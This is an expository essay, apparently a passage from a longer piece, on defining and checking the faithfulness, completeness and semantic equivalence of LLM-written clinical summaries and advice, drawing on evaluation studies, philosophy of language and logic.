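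Labeling each sentence separately may still be too coarse. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on about 10,000 sentences that people had labeled one by one, using an LLM to split each into about five claims. For every judge on both datasets, the average of the claim scores fitted the labels better than the lowest score did. A small review of 20 approved sentences with a flagged claim confirmed errors in 9 of them.

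### Both scores for Ms A's summary

The summary of Ms A's note reads: "Ms A's INR was slightly high on Tuesday (3.8). She skipped one warfarin dose. She will be retested on Friday." Its scores depend on how strict the reader is.

| Reader | Sentence scores | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the skipped dose | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Also rejects the retest, which was only an instruction | 1, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
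| Also rejects "slightly high" | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reader's lowest score is 0, so all three agree that the summary is unfaithful. But an annotator who approves summaries that are mostly right would accept it on the most generous reading.

Splitting the sentences into smaller claims raises the average score. The summary could be divided into seven claims: the INR was 3.8, the reading was on Tuesday, it was slightly high, Ms A skipped a dose, the dose was warfarin, she will have a retest, and it will be on Friday. The generous reader accepts six of the seven, for an average of 0.86. If the summary also mentioned her target range, the average would rise to 7 out of 8, or 0.88. The higher average doesn't make the summary safer for a doctor who needs to know whether Ms A took the dose. The lowest score stays at 0 as long as the splitter keeps the claim that she skipped it.

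### What does agreement with human labels prove?

Developers usually choose between checkers by comparing them with human labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels in a benchmark wrongly approve a summary with one false sentence. A checker that applied the definition perfectly would score 90%, while one that missed the same sentences as the annotators would score 100%, so developers would pick the worse checker. As Zhang and colleagues point out, agreement shows that a checker behaves like the annotators, but not that it detects every unsupported sentence.

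The same problem can affect training. Ye and colleagues note that people who compare summaries judge them overall and may ignore factual errors, so a model trained on their preferences can learn to ignore those errors too. They instead score pairs of summaries with automatic metrics and train only on pairs where the metrics agree about which is better. This filters out pairs that only one metric misjudges, but pairs that all the metrics misjudge remain in the training data.

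Even a high correlation with careful human scores may not help someone check a single summary. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, combine separate scores for names, relationships and quantities in a way that heavily penalizes a low score on any one of them. Their measure has a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, but this compares average scores for 16 summarization systems. That is evidence that the measure can help rank systems, but it doesn't show that the measure can detect whether a particular summary is faithful. The measure also accepts numbers within 5% of the original, to allow for rounding, so an INR of 3.9 would match Ms A's 3.8.

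A checker can be tested on deliberate errors, without relying on annotators' overall impressions. Katwe and colleagues include summaries in which they have swapped numbers or reversed relationships, and a useful checker should score these below the originals. A clinic could do something similar by taking summaries that a clinician has carefully checked, changing one weekday or dose in each, and counting how many changes the checker catches. This would estimate how often it catches that kind of error. The estimate wouldn't cover other changes, such as "was told to skip" becoming "skipped", unless the clinic included them in the test.

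## What must a summary or a piece of advice include?

An empty summary is faithful to any source. Ms A's summary has a milder form of the same problem because it leaves out her two nosebleeds. Checking its sentences against the note can't reveal the omission, since none of them is about nosebleeds.

Omissions may be more common than false additions. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patients' records, in which clinicians found 46 omissions and 5 unsupported statements.

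### Can logic define an omission?

Van Deemter (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination*, discusses a pair of definitions that Ondřej Dušek and Zdeněk Kasner proposed in 2020 for programs that turn data into text. A hallucination is output that does not follow from the input. An omission is input that does not follow from the output. Suppose the input is that restaurant x is Italian and cheap:

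| Output | Does it follow from the input? | Does the input follow from it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| x is an affordable Italian restaurant | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| x is an Italian restaurant | Yes | No | Omission |
| x is an affordable vegetarian Italian restaurant | No | Yes | Hallucination |
| x is a vegetarian restaurant | No | No | Both |

For a summary S of a source D, faithfulness requires that D entails S (D ⊨ S), and the absence of omissions requires that S entails D (S ⊨ D). A program that has to express everything in its input should meet both conditions. But the second condition makes almost every summary defective, because it counts leaving out anything the reader can't deduce as an omission. Ms A's summary, for example, fails because nobody could work out from it that she is 71.

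Some useless texts also meet the condition. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so "Ms A's INR was 3.8 and was not 3.8" entails the whole note and counts as perfectly complete. Faithfulness has a similar problem, because an empty text is perfectly faithful.

Van Deemter concludes that S ⊨ D needs "nontrivial modification" for summaries, because only the most important parts of the source have to appear. One way to modify it is to choose a set K of facts that matter and require:

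*S ⊨ k for every fact k in K.*

Checking whether a summary expresses a given fact is an entailment problem, with the usual difficulties. Logic doesn't help with choosing K, because K depends on the reader and the purpose.

### Where can a list of important facts come from?

One way to decide what a summary must include is to see what other people include. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the pyramid method in 2004 because they believed that no single summary of a text is the best one. Several people summarize the same source, and annotators identify the content units in their summaries, which are facts that may be worded differently. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it. A new summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total that a summary with the same number of units could reach.

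Suppose four clinicians summarize Ms A's note, with these invented results:

| Content unit | Weight | In the LLM's summary? |
|---|---|---|
| Her INR was 3.8 | 4 | Yes |
| She was told to skip a dose | 3 | Yes, if "skipped" counts as a match |
| She has had two nosebleeds | 3 | No |
| She has a retest on Friday | 3 | Yes |
| Her target range is 2 to 3 | 2 | No |
| She has atrial fibrillation | 1 | No |

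The LLM's summary has three units with a total weight of 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. No other three units have a higher total, so the summary scores 10/10 even though it omits the nosebleeds.

A later version of the score uses the typical length of the human summaries instead. The clinicians included 16 units between them, or four each on average, and the four highest-weighted units have a total weight of 13. The LLM's summary then scores 10/13, or about 0.77. The lower score shows that something is missing, but leaving out the retest instead of the nosebleeds would have lowered it by the same amount, because the weights are based on how many people mentioned a fact, not on how much harm could result if the reader doesn't learn it.

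The four clinicians would also have written different summaries for a receptionist. Karen Spärck Jones, a pioneer of information retrieval, argued in "Automatic summarising: factors and directions" (1999) that purpose is central to designing and judging summaries. She divided purpose into the situation, the audience and the use. For example, a summary that helps someone decide whether to open the full note can omit much that a summary replacing the note must include. Stating the purpose narrows the choice of facts, but someone with medical knowledge still has to infer "include any bleeding" from "the doctor will set the next warfarin dose".

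Experts can take that step in advance by listing the required facts for a whole type of task. A list for warfarin decisions might include the latest INR, the target range, the current dose, any bleeding and any new medicines. Someone checking against this list would notice the missing nosebleeds. They would also notice that Ms A's note doesn't give her current dose, so a summary could include it only by inventing it. But the list would leave out anything its writers hadn't thought of, such as a plan to have a tooth out on Thursday.

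Some items matter far more than others, so counting how many a text covers isn't enough. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test by Ismail and colleagues with 184 criteria across five clinical scenarios. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32% to 42% of the safety-critical ones.

### How true statements mislead by what they leave out

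Some omissions leave the reader with a false belief. The philosopher Paul Grice explained how this can happen in "Logic and Conversation" (1975). He argued that people expect one another to follow certain maxims in conversation. One is the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the purpose requires and no more. In one of his examples, a teacher writes a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The letter says only that the student's English is excellent and that he came to tutorials regularly. The reader knows that the teacher could have said more, and concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

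Grice's teacher wants the reader to draw that conclusion, and it may well be correct. But readers draw conclusions from silence in the same way when the silence is accidental. Van Deemter adapts a logical analysis of lying and misleading by Chiaki Sakama and colleagues (2010) to describe such cases. With q for "Ms A has had nosebleeds", a summary withholds information if:

1. q is true;
2. the summary does not communicate q;
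3. the reader believes that if q were true, the summary would communicate it.

A reader who notices that the summary doesn't mention nosebleeds will then infer that there were none. Van Deemter's example is a weather forecast that doesn't mention a hurricane. The summary also leaves out Ms A's age, but nobody would infer anything false from that.

Condition 3 depends on what the reader believes, so the same summary can mislead one doctor and not another. The clinic could make the condition false by printing "This summary does not cover symptoms" at the top. The doctor would then no longer infer that Ms A had no bleeding, but would still not know about the nosebleeds. A summary can therefore be incomplete without misleading anyone.

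### What would a reasonable patient want to know?

Advice often has no source text to compare it with. Suppose Ms A tells a chatbot that she takes warfarin and asks what would help her sore knee. The chatbot replies that ibuprofen relieves joint pain. That is true, but the reply leaves out that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding.

Courts have faced a similar question about what doctors must tell patients. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told Jerry Canterbury that his back operation carried a risk of paralysis, which the surgeon put at about 1%. Canterbury was paralyzed after the operation and a fall from his hospital bed. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that doctors should normally disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider significant when deciding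 about the treatment. It rejected the rule that doctors need to disclose only what other doctors customarily disclose.

The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery had diabetes, which meant a 9% to 10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because the chance of serious harm to the baby was very small. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and he was born with severe disabilities. The court added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would consider it significant. It held that materiality depends not only on percentages but also on factors such as the nature of the risk and its effect on the patient's life.

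This test can serve as a definition of K for advice, and it clearly covers the warning about ibuprofen. By analogy, Ms A's summary should include whatever a reasonable doctor would consider significant when setting her dose. Courts decide real cases with this test, but they do so one at a time, after hearing evidence, and usually after an injury has drawn attention to one risk. A chatbot has to consider every risk beforehand and leave out most of them, because the important warning would be easy to miss in a reply that listed them all.

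### Do clinicians agree on what is missing?

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) presents a scoring form that physicians can use to rate AI-written clinical summaries. On this form, an omission is pertinent if the missing information could directly affect decisions about care, and potentially pertinent if the information is useful to know but requires no action. For example, leaving out a bone density scan is a pertinent omission if a specialist has recommended that the family doctor arrange it, but only a potentially pertinent one if the specialist has already ordered it.

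A summary with no omissions of either kind scores 5, one with a single pertinent omission scores 3, and one with several pertinent omissions scores 1. Ms A's summary would score 2 if a doctor counted only the nosebleeds as pertinent and several other missing facts as potentially pertinent. It would score 1 if the doctor also counted her target range as pertinent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement among five trained physicians was 0.42 for this item and 0.77 for whether the summary cited its sources properly.

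Lin and colleagues try to learn what a summary should include from clinicians' past decisions. They took the records of 5,000 hospital admissions, each with a summary by a clinician, and had an LLM label each of the 2.9 million sentences in the records by whether that admission's summary reflected it. A smaller model then learned to predict these labels. To check a new AI-written summary, the system picks the 100 sentences in the record that it predicts a clinician would be most likely to include, and an LLM identifies those the summary doesn't cover.

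This resembles the pyramid method, but it uses one human summary for each of thousands of patients instead of several for one patient. It has a similar weakness, because the model will give a low score to any important fact that clinicians habitually leave out.

Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten candidates for each of 25 AI-written summaries:

| Importance predicted by | Confirmed by at least one clinician | Confirmed by both |
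|---|---|---|
| The trained model | 141 of 250 (56.4%) | 71 of 250 (28.4%) |
| An LLM judge | 83 of 250 (33.2%) | 17 of 250 (6.8%) |

Learning from past summaries therefore worked much better than asking an LLM what was important. But the two clinicians disagreed with each other about 70 of the trained model's candidates, almost as many as they both confirmed. They usually rejected candidates as unimportant, and less often as already covered by the summary.

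The review doesn't show how many omissions the system missed, because nobody searched the full records for them. It also included no decoys, such as facts the summary already covered, so it can't show how readily the clinicians would confirm a false candidate.

### LLM judges notice additions more than omissions

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether LLMs can find omissions in clinical notes. They built pairs of notes from transcripts of medical consultations. One note in each pair was complete according to a list of facts from the transcript, and the other was the same except for one error. In the pairs used for evaluation, 293 of the flawed notes left out a fact and 202 contained an addition or alteration. They compared eight versions of an LLM judge, which differed in what they checked, whether they gave a verdict or a score, and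 how many times they ran.

When a note contained an addition or alteration, the eight judges ranked it below the unflawed version 79% to 94% of the time, counting ties as half. When a note had an omission, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would get 50%. The best judge on omissions, reviewing one note at a time, flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, so its warnings barely distinguished the two.

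Fox and colleagues suggest that omissions are harder for the judge to catch because there is no text in the note to check. The judge can compare an invented allergy with the transcript, but to find a missing one it has to search the whole transcript. Doctors may not have the same weakness. The researchers cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

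All eight judges used the same GPT-family model with no extra time to reason. Allowing one to reason at length raised its result on omissions from 57% to 67% on a subset of the pairs. The gap between additions and omissions remained when two of the designs used a Gemini model instead.

A judge can also call a text incomplete for the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on answers to patients' medical questions. It counts an answer as incomplete if the missing information could lead a patient to make an unsafe decision or delay necessary care. This definition is narrower than the legal test, since a patient may attach significance to a fact that does not affect safety.

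A judge scored a random complete answer above a random incomplete one between 49% and 66% of the time (an AUC of 0.49 to 0.66), where guessing would give 50%. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

When a judge and the clinicians agreed that an answer was incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, and they named entirely different gaps in 30.2%. These figures come from GPT-5 Mini, which compared the reasons and was also one of the three judges. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the judge wanted advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as preeclampsia. A program that revised the answer to satisfy the judge would leave out the clinician's warning.

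The judge may have been right here, because a reasonable patient might want both warnings. To interpret the 24.6%, we would need to know how often two clinicians name the same gap. Lin and colleagues' reviewers give only a rough idea, since they looked at candidates that a program had already found. Even so, both confirmed only half of the omissions that at least one of them confirmed. DeLucia and colleagues also tested judges that are much weaker than current models, and the best of them was GPT-5 Mini.

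*The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern for AI-written material on rare diseases. The correlation between clinicians' and LLM judges' scores was about 0.34 for precision about timing, which is visible in the text, but only 0.12 for completeness.

### What recovers missed omissions?

Detection improves if the judge has specific facts to look for. Fox and colleagues replaced the open question "Is anything missing?" with four steps:

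1. An LLM lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. Another call removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades how important the rest are.
3. The judge looks for each fact in the note.
4. The program flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

The four-step method caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt told the judge to list the facts and then check each one, and gave it enough time to reason. It caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most of the omissions. The single prompt is cheaper to run but returns only a score, while the four-step method identifies the missing fact.

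Step 4 matters because averaging over all the facts would hide an omission. Each transcript had about 38 facts on the list, so leaving one out hardly changes the share that the note covers. That share averaged 95.3% for complete notes and 92.9% for notes with an omission. In one comparison, the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% of the omissions, while a cut-off on the share covered caught 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

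Another method, from *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026), replaces one fact at a time in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability an LLM assigns to the same summary. If Ms A's note said "two headaches" instead of "two nosebleeds", a summary that mentions nosebleeds should become much less probable, while the probability of one that omits them should barely change.

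With one replacement per fact, the method had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.78 on summaries of meetings. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also affected the probabilities. When the researchers subtracted this effect, the AUC fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, no better than the 0.64 they got by using an NLI model to check whether the summary entailed the fact. Someone also has to choose which fact to test.

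Most of the remaining judgment is in choosing which facts to include. In Fox and colleagues' study, two models graded the importance of the same details without written guidance and agreed little more than they would have by chance (0.18, where 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, agreement between two graders rose to 0.66, although the models and many of the details were different. A physician on the research team then graded ten facts that had triggered the rule. Without seeing the program's grades, the physician called only one fact critical, and six after a second look with more context. All ten seemed clinically material, so the disagreement was about how important a fact must be to count as critical.

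When the researchers extended the rule to facts of medium importance, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but also flagged 35.7% of the complete notes, because good notes routinely leave such facts out. Among real notes written by commercial AI products, even the original rule flagged 22.4% of those in which a review had found nothing wrong. A clinic therefore has to weigh missed facts against the time clinicians spend on false alarms, and the right balance may be different for allergies than for family history.

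People can even disagree about whether a fact is missing. In 57 of the test notes, the researchers removed the main statement of a fact but left a second mention, usually under another heading. The four-step method flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged four. A doctor who reads the whole note will find an allergy that appears only in a paragraph about treatment, but a pharmacist who checks only the allergy list won't.

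## When do two texts mean the same thing?

If a clinician had already approved a summary of Ms A's note, a checker would only need to decide whether a new summary means the same as the approved one, and wouldn't need a list of the facts that matter. De Moura's shortcut of proving a fast program equivalent to an obviously correct slow one relies on the same idea.

The method suits texts that people reuse. A pharmacist could approve the warning "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor tells you to" once, and a checker could compare each chatbot rewording with it. The method suits summaries less well, because someone would first have to approve a summary of each note. The checker would also reject a summary that improved on the approved one, such as by mentioning the nosebleeds when the approved one left them out.

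### Quine's circle

Quine (1951) argues in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that dictionary definitions can't explain what makes two expressions synonymous. Dictionary writers define "bachelor" as "unmarried man" because they think people already use the two expressions with the same meaning.

He then considers interchangeability. On this account, two expressions are synonymous if swapping them never changes whether a sentence is true, leaving aside cases like "bachelor of arts". How strict this test is depends on which sentences the language contains. Some languages have predicates and words like "not", "and" and "every", but no "necessarily". If every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, then "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" are interchangeable in such a language, even though they differ in meaning.

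Adding "necessarily" distinguishes "creature with a heart" from "creature with a kidney". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but "necessarily, every creature with a heart has a kidney" is false. This works only if "necessarily" applies just to sentences that are true because of their meanings, which philosophers call analytic. But the usual explanation of why "no bachelor is married" is analytic is that swapping synonyms turns it into a truth of logic, "no unmarried man is married". The argument, which Quine compares to "a closed curve in space", therefore explains synonymy through necessity, necessity through analyticity, and analyticity through synonymy.

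Because the definitions are circular, developers can't build a test for synonymy out of the other two notions. The circle doesn't prove that no two expressions are synonymous, and Quine accepts one clear case, in which someone introduces an abbreviation and stipulates what it stands for. He adds that for most purposes we need only care whether two expressions apply to the same things. That is risky in a clinic. If the patients there who take warfarin happen to be exactly those with atrial fibrillation, "patients on warfarin" and "patients with atrial fibrillation" pick out the same people, but a summary that swapped the two phrases could be wrong about the next patient.

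### Fermat, fortnights and attorneys

Rudolf Carnap proposed a stricter criterion in *Meaning and Necessity* (1947) for when two sentences express the same belief. He required them to be intensionally isomorphic, which means roughly that they have the same structure and their corresponding parts are logically equivalent. In a simple formal language, renaming variables and replacing names or predicates with logically equivalent ones must be enough to turn the first sentence into the second.

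Church (1954), in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief*, gives a counterexample. Let all the numbers be positive integers, and define two predicates:

*P(n): n is less than 3.*

*Q(n): there are x, y and z such that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ.*

By Fermat's Last Theorem, only 1 and 2 satisfy Q, so P and Q are true of the same numbers. Church supposes that the theorem is provable, as Andrew Wiles showed four decades later. P and Q are then logically equivalent, and Carnap's criterion lets us swap them. But someone who thinks the theorem is false believes that some number satisfies Q and not P. Replacing Q with P turns this into the belief that some number satisfies P and not P, which that person doesn't hold.

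Church therefore replaced "logically equivalent" with "synonymous" and required the rules of a language to specify which of its expressions are synonyms. The designer of an artificial language can write such rules, but nobody has written them for English. Church had to decide for himself that "fortnight" is synonymous with "a period of fourteen days" and not with "a period of two weeks", because English dictionaries don't settle the point.

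Benson Mates had already raised a puzzle in 1950 that seems to threaten any such criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Applications of the Logistic Method* explains it with "lawyer" and "attorney":

1. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that lawyers are wealthy.
2. Nobody doubts that whoever believes that lawyers are wealthy believes that attorneys are wealthy.

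Sentence 1 seems true. Sentence 2 seems false, because some philosophers think that a man who takes "attorney" to mean "law student" could believe that lawyers are wealthy without believing that attorneys are. The two sentences differ only in a synonym, so apparently swapping synonyms can make a true sentence false. The same argument works for any pair of synonyms.

Hilary Putnam accepted this and looked for a subtler rule. Church denied that anyone doubts sentence 2. His version of the puzzle used "fortnight", and since German has no single word for a fortnight, both sentences have the same German translation. In German, then, it is a contradiction to say that someone doubts one but not the other, and Church argued that the choice of language can't affect whether the claim is true. He concluded that the philosophers really doubt whether the English phrase "believes that attorneys are wealthy"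 describes everyone whom "believes that lawyers are wealthy" describes.

Tyler Burge objected in 1978 that people who know the obvious truth that "attorney" applies to attorneys can turn this doubt about words back into a doubt about lawyers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article replies that someone who doesn't know what "attorney" means can't do this. That doesn't fully answer Burge's objection, because the doubters in Church's example know English well, and the article concedes that Church never explains how such people could doubt the claim about words.

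The puzzle arises only in sentences about what people believe, doubt or know, but medical notes contain many of these. If Ms A has never heard the word "epistaxis", which means nosebleed, readers may accept "Ms A knows that she has had two nosebleeds" but hesitate over "Ms A knows that she has had two episodes of epistaxis".

### The same truth, information or effect?

Without "Ms A knows that", the pair is simpler:

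- Ms A has had two nosebleeds this month.
- Ms A has had two episodes of epistaxis this month.

These sentences have the same truth conditions, since no situation makes one true and the other false. Whether they give the same information depends on the reader. Ms A's doctor learns the same thing from both, but Ms A may learn little from the second. They can also differ in effect. If Ms A looks up the medical term, she gets the same information from both sentences, but the term may still worry her more and prompt her to phone the clinic.

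Two sentences can differ only slightly in their effect on a listener. In *A Puzzle about Responses and Congruence of Meaning*, Suppes (1984) imagines that Jones takes less than 200 milliseconds to agree that Cicero was bald, but longer to agree that Tully was, although "Tully" is another name for Cicero. If sameness of meaning required identical reaction times, there would be hardly any paraphrases. Suppes proposes a hierarchy of "congruences" of meaning instead of a single relation.

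Engineers who design systems to transmit meaning instead of exact words face a similar choice. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) surveys ways to measure success, separates preserving the message's meaning from accomplishing the receiver's task, and finds no universal criterion. For the ibuprofen warning, a clinic might care most about whether patients avoid the drug, which can't be established by comparing the two texts alone.

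*Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (Aperstein, Gottlib and colleagues, 2025) defines two texts as equivalent in information if they answer the same questions. One text includes another if it answers every question the other does. Ms A's note answers "Has she had any bleeding?" and her summary doesn't, so comparing the questions they answer also shows what the summary is missing. A text can answer endlessly many questions, so in practice the researchers use a sample.

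Taken literally, the definition doesn't depend on what the answers are. "Her INR was 3.8" and "Her INR was 2.8" both answer "What was her INR?", so they would count as equivalent. Aperstein and colleagues suggest that the framework could detect contradictions by finding questions to which the texts give "semantically different answers". A checker would then have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, which is the original problem again, though it is often easier for short answers.

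### Entailment in both directions

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that "carry the same meaning", which takes the relation for granted. A common operational test uses entailment instead:

*A and B mean the same if A ⊨ B and B ⊨ A.*

Under strict entailment, two texts mean the same thing if each entails the other, so that they are true under the same conditions. The two sentences about nosebleeds meet this standard. In one of Wahle's examples, "My chihuahua is sick" entails "My dog is sick", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the speaker's dog could be a poodle. Those two sentences are interchangeable only for a listener who already knows which dog the speaker means.

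Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, used the test to estimate how uncertain an LLM is about an answer. If a model answers a question ten times and the answers vary, it may be unsure of the facts or may only be varying the wording. Their measure, semantic entropy, ignores variation in wording:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Put an answer into an existing group if it and a member of that group entail each other. Otherwise, start a new group.
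3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, and calculate the entropy of the groups.

In step 2, an NLI model checks for entailment, with the question included alongside each answer. "Paris" on its own entails nothing, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Suppose an LLM answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. Using natural logarithms, the entropy of the wordings is:

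*−(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.94.*

Once the two Paris answers are in one group, the entropy is much lower:

*−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.33.*

Kuhn and colleagues tested the grouping by labeling 300 answers by hand. The NLI model's judgments were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ran a larger study, *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, which sampled ten answers per question and tested 30 combinations of model and task. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. It measures only how much the answers differ in meaning, so it is zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it can't detect that kind of error.

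The method also separated answers that most readers would put together. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered "in 1998" and sometimes "on 1 October 1998". The date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues say the difference probably doesn't matter here, but it would if the question were about the day a patient stopped taking warfarin.

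Longer texts are harder to compare because they may agree only in part. For paragraph-length biographies, the researchers split each text into claims, had an LLM write questions that each claim would answer, and compared short answers to those questions.

### Darwin, with and without a date

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that two-way entailment is the wrong comparison for answers to questions. One of their questions is who wrote *The Origin of Species*. The shortest correct answer is "Charles Darwin", and the longest adds that he published the book in 1859.

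They collected 1,000 such pairs by taking the shortest and longest correct answers from 20 attempts at each question. An NLI model gave the pairs an average entailment probability of 0.291 across both directions. Their operator, a model they trained to compare answers to the same question, gave the pairs an average score of 0.801.

By the strict definition, two-way entailment should fail for the Darwin pair, because "Charles Darwin" doesn't entail anything about 1859. But that can't fully explain the low average. If the NLI model had always detected that the longer answer entails the shorter one, the average would have been at least 0.5. The model also averaged only 0.265 on 1,000 pairs like "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", which entail each other given the question.

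The 0.291 and the 0.801 are also on different scales. The NLI model's score is a probability, while the operator's is a cosine similarity, which measures how closely the lists of numbers representing two texts point in the same direction. A model that rated every pair as similar would also score highly on these pairs. Better evidence comes from 1,000 pairs of contradictory answers, such as two that are identical except that one credits Darwin and the other Alfred Wallace. A general-purpose model gave these pairs an average similarity of 0.91. After Hoche and colleagues trained it to place correct answers to the same question close together and incorrect ones farther away, the average fell to 0.45.

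The new operator also improved semantic entropy, raising its average AUC from 0.610 to 0.726 over 18 combinations of model and dataset. But it measures whether two texts give the same answer to one question. If the longer answer had named the right author but wrongly dated the book to 1895, the operator might well still have matched it with "Charles Darwin". That error could be harmless in a quiz, but a checker comparing a summary with an approved one must detect a wrong date.

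### From "slightly high" to "dangerously high"

Sorting texts into groups by meaning requires an equivalence relation, as *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) points out. Under such a relation, every text is equivalent to itself. If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A. If A is equivalent to B and B to C, then A is equivalent to C. This last property is called transitivity.

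Strict two-way entailment is transitive. Similarity above a threshold isn't, as a chain of near-paraphrases shows. Suppose a model represents five sentences as arrows in a plane, each at an angle of 20° to the one before, and a checker treats two sentences as equivalent if their cosine similarity is at least 0.9. Neighbours in the chain have a similarity of cos 20°, or 0.94, so every step passes. These invented figures compare each sentence with the first:

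| Sentence | Angle from the first | Similarity to the first | Equivalent to the first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her INR was slightly high. | 0° | 1.00 | Yes |
| Her INR was somewhat high. | 20° | 0.94 | Yes |
| Her INR was high. | 40° | 0.77 | No |
| Her INR was very high. | 60° | 0.50 | No |
| Her INR was dangerously high. | 80° | 0.17 | No |

At this threshold, "slightly high" is equivalent to "somewhat high", and "somewhat high" to "high", but "slightly high" isn't equivalent to "high". Raising the threshold to 0.95 would break this chain, but a chain with smaller steps would have the same problem. Only a threshold of 1 rules out every such chain, and it accepts only sentences that the model represents by arrows pointing in exactly the same direction.

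If equivalence isn't transitive, the groups depend on the procedure used to form them. Kuhn and colleagues assume that it is transitive, so they compare each new answer with only one member of each group. *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms* (2025) describes a version that uses the group's first member. In that version, if "slightly high" comes first, "somewhat high" joins its group but "high" doesn't. If "somewhat high" comes first, both of the others join its group, so the order of the answers determines whether "slightly high" and "high" are treated as having the same meaning.

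*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) avoids this by putting two texts in the same group whenever a chain of similar texts connects them. The result no longer depends on the order, but all five sentences end up together, including "slightly high" and "dangerously high".

An NLI model doesn't guarantee transitivity either. It only estimates entailment, so it can match each text in a chain to the next without matching the first to the last. A checker can limit the resulting errors by comparing each new text directly with the approved one, never with an earlier rewording that passed. It then doesn't need to sort texts into groups, although someone still has to choose the threshold for a match.

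### Can logic settle it?

First-order logic is a formal language with predicates, variables, and symbols for "not", "and", "or", "every" and "some". It defines equivalence exactly: two sentences are equivalent if they are true in the same models. In 1936, Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no program can decide, for every first-order sentence, whether it is valid, meaning true in every model. A sentence is valid exactly when it is equivalent to a known logical truth such as "p or not p", so a program that could decide equivalence for every pair of sentences could also decide validity. Therefore, no such program exists.

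If two sentences are equivalent, a program that searches through all possible proofs will eventually find a proof that they are, but the search may never end if they aren't.

In some restricted languages, a program can always determine whether two sentences are equivalent. If sentences contain only whole statements joined by words like "and", "or" and "not", the program can use a truth table. For example, let S stand for "Ms A skipped the dose" and M for "Ms A missed the retest". Checking the four combinations of true and false confirms that "not (S and M)" is equivalent to "not S or not M". Equivalence is also decidable if every predicate applies to one thing at a time, as in "x takes warfarin". With predicates for relations, such as "x told y", equivalence is undecidable in general, but it is decidable if sentences use no more than two variables.

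Church and Turing's result rules out a program that correctly compares every pair of formulas, but a clinical summary would probably translate into short formulas, many of which a program could compare easily. The program could answer "don't know" when a search took too long.

Nor do the decidable languages solve the problem, because the procedures apply to formulas and somebody has to translate the text first. Suppose the approved summary says that Ms A's INR was "slightly high" and the new one says "a little high". If the translator represents both phrases with the predicate *Slight*, the formulas are identical. If the translator uses *Slight* for one and *Little* for the other, they aren't equivalent unless someone adds a rule:

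*for every x, Slight(x) if and only if Little(x).*

Either way, the translator or the author of the rule decides whether the phrases mean the same thing, and the program only works out the consequences. Translating the formula back into English as a check doesn't avoid this decision, because someone must still judge whether the result means the same thing as the original sentence.

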